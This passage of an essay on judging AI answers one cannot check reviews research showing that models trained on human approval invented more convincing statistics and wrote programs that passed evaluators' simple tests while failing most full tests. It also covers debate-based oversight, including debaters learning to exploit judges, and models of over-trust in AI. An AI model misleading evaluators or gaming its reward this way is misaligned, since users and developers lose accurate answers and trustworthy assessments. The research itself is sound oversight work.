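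The researchers trained two small language models. One answered questions about passages several thousand words long, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The 35 evaluators were experienced readers who earned extra for correct judgments. They could consult the passage but had only three minutes to decide whether the answer was right, and most people would have needed more than ten minutes to read the whole passage. The other model wrote programs. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

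Wen and colleagues knew the right answers, so they could compare what people approved of with what was correct. They trained the question-answering model in two ways, once on the public's general preferences about chatbots and once on people's judgments of similar answers. For the programs, they used passing the two simplest tests as a stand-in for human approval, after seeing that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests.

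| | Questions, general preferences | Questions, judgments of similar answers | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how often people approved | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong answers approved, before training | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved, after training | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |
| Mistaken judgments, before training | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| Mistaken judgments, after training | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |

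Training made the models hardly any more accurate. In the second column, evaluators' detection rate fell from 59% to 35%, and they ended up making more mistakes than they would have by tossing a coin. The evaluators were trying at least as hard as before, since they used the full three minutes on the questions before and after training and spent slightly longer on the programs after it.

The trained question-answering model invented statistics that sounded more convincing, and it contradicted itself less when it argued for a wrong answer. Programs became harder to read after training, so students relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the untrained model's program. Yet the trained model's program passed every test the students wrote, while the untrained model's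 program failed the first one.

The programming result comes partly from the study's design, since the researchers rewarded the model for passing simple tests. The question-answering results don't have that problem. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the problem came from rewarding approval. These were small models from 2023, and evaluators with more time would catch more errors. But a user reading a chatbot's answer on a phone may well spend less than three minutes on it and have no passage to check it against.

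Wen and colleagues point out that developers could be fooled in the same way. Anyone who judged the models by approval would have concluded that training had improved them.

### Two AIs arguing before a less informed judge

One proposed remedy is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues introduced in 2018. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. Each debater is meant to expose flaws in the other's case that the judge would otherwise miss.

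Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) gave the AIs access to a text that the judges couldn't see. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and the stronger AI judges reached about 76% accuracy with debate, compared with 93% for a judge who could read the text. When the researchers made the AIs more persuasive, judges became more accurate with debate and less accurate with consultancy. Language models already argue well for correct answers, so extra persuasiveness helped consultants mostly when they argued for wrong ones, whereas in a debate the opponent became more persuasive too.

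That setting favours debate, because the debaters can quote evidence that the judge cannot otherwise see. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews later work and reports that, without this advantage, debate hasn't consistently beaten judges who answer the question themselves. Another 2026 study found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

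Carro and colleagues ran their own experiments, without hidden text, with 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between two statements and rated their confidence. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of at most 100 words each, and chose again. For others, a single copy argued for one of the statements.

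Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Always believing the consultant would give an accuracy close to 48.8% if it argued for each statement about equally often.

The advantage of debate is uncertain. Judging from the percentages, about 90 people saw a debate and 80 saw a consultant. By a rough calculation, the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance, and so could the gap between 57.6% and the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started unusually low, at 41% on a two-option question, so its score would rise if people merely became unsure and guessed. Accuracy improved most clearly, from 46% to 65%, when groups voted after a debate and confident members' votes counted for more.

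Confidence after reading a debate was also a useful sign of accuracy. Readers who rated their confidence at least 75 on a 100-point scale were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all readers. This is more encouraging than Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz, where people's confidence was misplaced.

Other judges were AIs. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though that drop may be chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. An earlier study of claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), had more encouraging results. With debate, AI judges playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, and human judges 70.1%.

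Developers want to use debate in training so that a weaker judge rewards correct answers instead of persuasive ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested this by showing a judge a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument about the answer. It also cites a 2025 study of four games in which debate was the most successful way to oversee a stronger system, but every method succeeded less often as the stronger system's lead grew. Carro and colleagues mention two results from 2026. In one, training models on debates made them less likely to earn reward by cheating than standard training with AI feedback did. In the other, debaters became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

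### When a better AI leads to worse work

People who can't judge an AI's answers may also misjudge how much checking it needs. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, published a mathematical model of this in August. A worker sets up a project, the AI attempts it, and the worker reviews the result and corrects it if necessary. More review makes each project likelier to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects:

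chance of success = 1 − (1 − AI's success rate) × e^(−review time)

number of projects = working time ÷ (set-up time + review time)

The worker picks the review time she expects to give her the most successful projects. If she knows how good the AI is, a better AI never does harm. If she overrates it enough, a better AI can leave her with fewer successes than a worse one would, or even fewer than she would have had without AI.

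Suppose she works 40 hours a week, setting up each project takes 40 minutes, and ten minutes of review fixes 63% of the AI's failures. Without AI, she would spend about 19 minutes on each project after setting it up. The table shows how many projects she completes successfully per week with each of three AIs, which she overrates to the same degree in the model's terms.

| AI's real success rate | What she believes | Successes if she judged it accurately | Actual successes |
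|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 35 | 35 |
| 26% | 50% | 36 | 36 |
| 50% | 80% | 39 | 30 |
| 80% | 98% | 48 | 48 |

With the first AI, she still reviews each project for 11 minutes, which catches most of its failures. With the second, she believes she gains more by starting another project than by reviewing this one, so she stops reviewing. She completes 60 projects a week and half of them fail. The last AI is good enough that skipping the review is the right decision, so overrating it does her no harm.

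Underrating an AI is less dangerous in this model. The worker reviews too much and finishes fewer projects than she could, but a better AI never lowers her output.

These results depend on strong assumptions. In the model, a failed project earns nothing but does no further damage, whereas a wrong legal filing can do far more harm than wasting the time it took. The worker in the model also never corrects her mistaken belief. Qi and Wang defend this by arguing that AI systems change quickly and perform differently from task to task, and that people often see outcomes only for the advice they follow, as in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model of the doctor and her biopsies. That is plausible for a single task, but a worker who saw half her projects fail would surely notice, so the danger is greatest where failures stay hidden.

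### How a novice can choose between experts

Philosophers worked on the general problem before chatbots existed. Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree when she doesn't know enough to judge the question herself. The tenant would face this problem if two chatbots gave her opposite answers about her eviction. Goldman proposed five kinds of evidence a novice could use.

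A reader could compare the experts' arguments. She may not be able to tell whether their technical premises are true, but she can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman warned that a polished argument can mislead, and with AI this is probably the weakest of his five clues. Wen and colleagues showed that training can make a model better at arguing for wrong answers without improving its answers, and people in Hackenburg and colleagues' study could hardly tell which persuaders were inaccurate. This clue is more useful when an opponent attacks the argument, but the debate experiments suggest the improvement is small.

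Agreement among other experts also counts as evidence, as long as they reached their views independently. Suppose two chatbots are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their mistakes are unrelated and they agree, the chance that they are right is 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. If the second always gives the same answer as the first, the chance remains 80%. Real chatbots fall between these two cases because they learn from much of the same text. When Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a conjecture about algebraic circuits in November, hours apart, Aaronson thought the techniques looked similar. Agreement between two answers from the same model is even weaker evidence than agreement between two models.

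Thirdly, she could look at what other experts think of these two, including through degrees and professional licences. For AI, published benchmark scores and outside evaluations partly serve this purpose, but they measure a model's average performance, not the quality of the answer in front of her. Specialists do assess the particular answer when they examine an important proof, but no one does this for the tenant. For example, OpenAI arranged for Russell Impagliazzo, Mohan Paturi and Ryan Williams to verify and study its refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi had introduced in 1999.

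The fourth clue is evidence of interests and biases. A company gains from announcing that its model has solved a famous problem, which is a reason to doubt an announcement without a proof, but the company's interest doesn't affect the kernel's check of a proof. A chatbot has no financial interest of its own, but its training can bias it in a similar way if it was rewarded for pleasing people. The tenant couldn't discover this bias by asking a second chatbot that shared it.

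Goldman's last clue is the expert's track record, which a novice can often check even when she can't follow the expert's reasoning. For example, she can see whether an eclipse happens when an astronomer predicted it would. Lean lets her check a model's record on proofs in a similar way, since anyone can see whether the kernel accepted them. But proving fifty theorems is little evidence that a model knows the eviction law in the tenant's state.

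### Reasonable and unfounded deference

Trusting an answer without understanding it can be rational. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that a person can have good reason to believe something because she has good reason to think that others have the evidence for it. This is why nearly everyone believes that smoking causes cancer. Fortnow similarly wrote that he hadn't verified the refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis but considered it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. By then there was a Lean proof and a separate paper from Anthropic, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each written a simpler proof. If the result had been wrong, the work on at least one of these would probably have revealed it.

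People can have good reason to trust the kernel even if, as a critic could object, it has no evidence in Hardwig's sense because it understands nothing. They know from experience that its method would very probably have rejected a wrong answer. People trust a calculator's long division for the same reason, without supposing that it understands numbers.

The tenant's trust may feel the same to her as Fortnow's did to him. Chatbots deserve their reputation for solving hard problems, and hers answered fluently, but a wrong answer would have looked the same to her. With little effort, she could ask the chatbot for the statute and read it, since the text of a law is often easier to check than a prediction of how a judge will apply it. Lean helps in a similar way, by making an answer easier to check than to find.

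Even someone who is right to trust a proof because Lean has checked it may be unable to adapt the argument to a related problem or explain it to a student, because she knows that the theorem is true but not why. Aaronson expects that mathematicians will be satisfied with the Riemann proof only when they can reconstruct its ideas, which will probably take years. Moshkovitz had never doubted the unique games conjecture, and it now has a Lean proof, but she still thinks there may be another proof built on a more natural construction.
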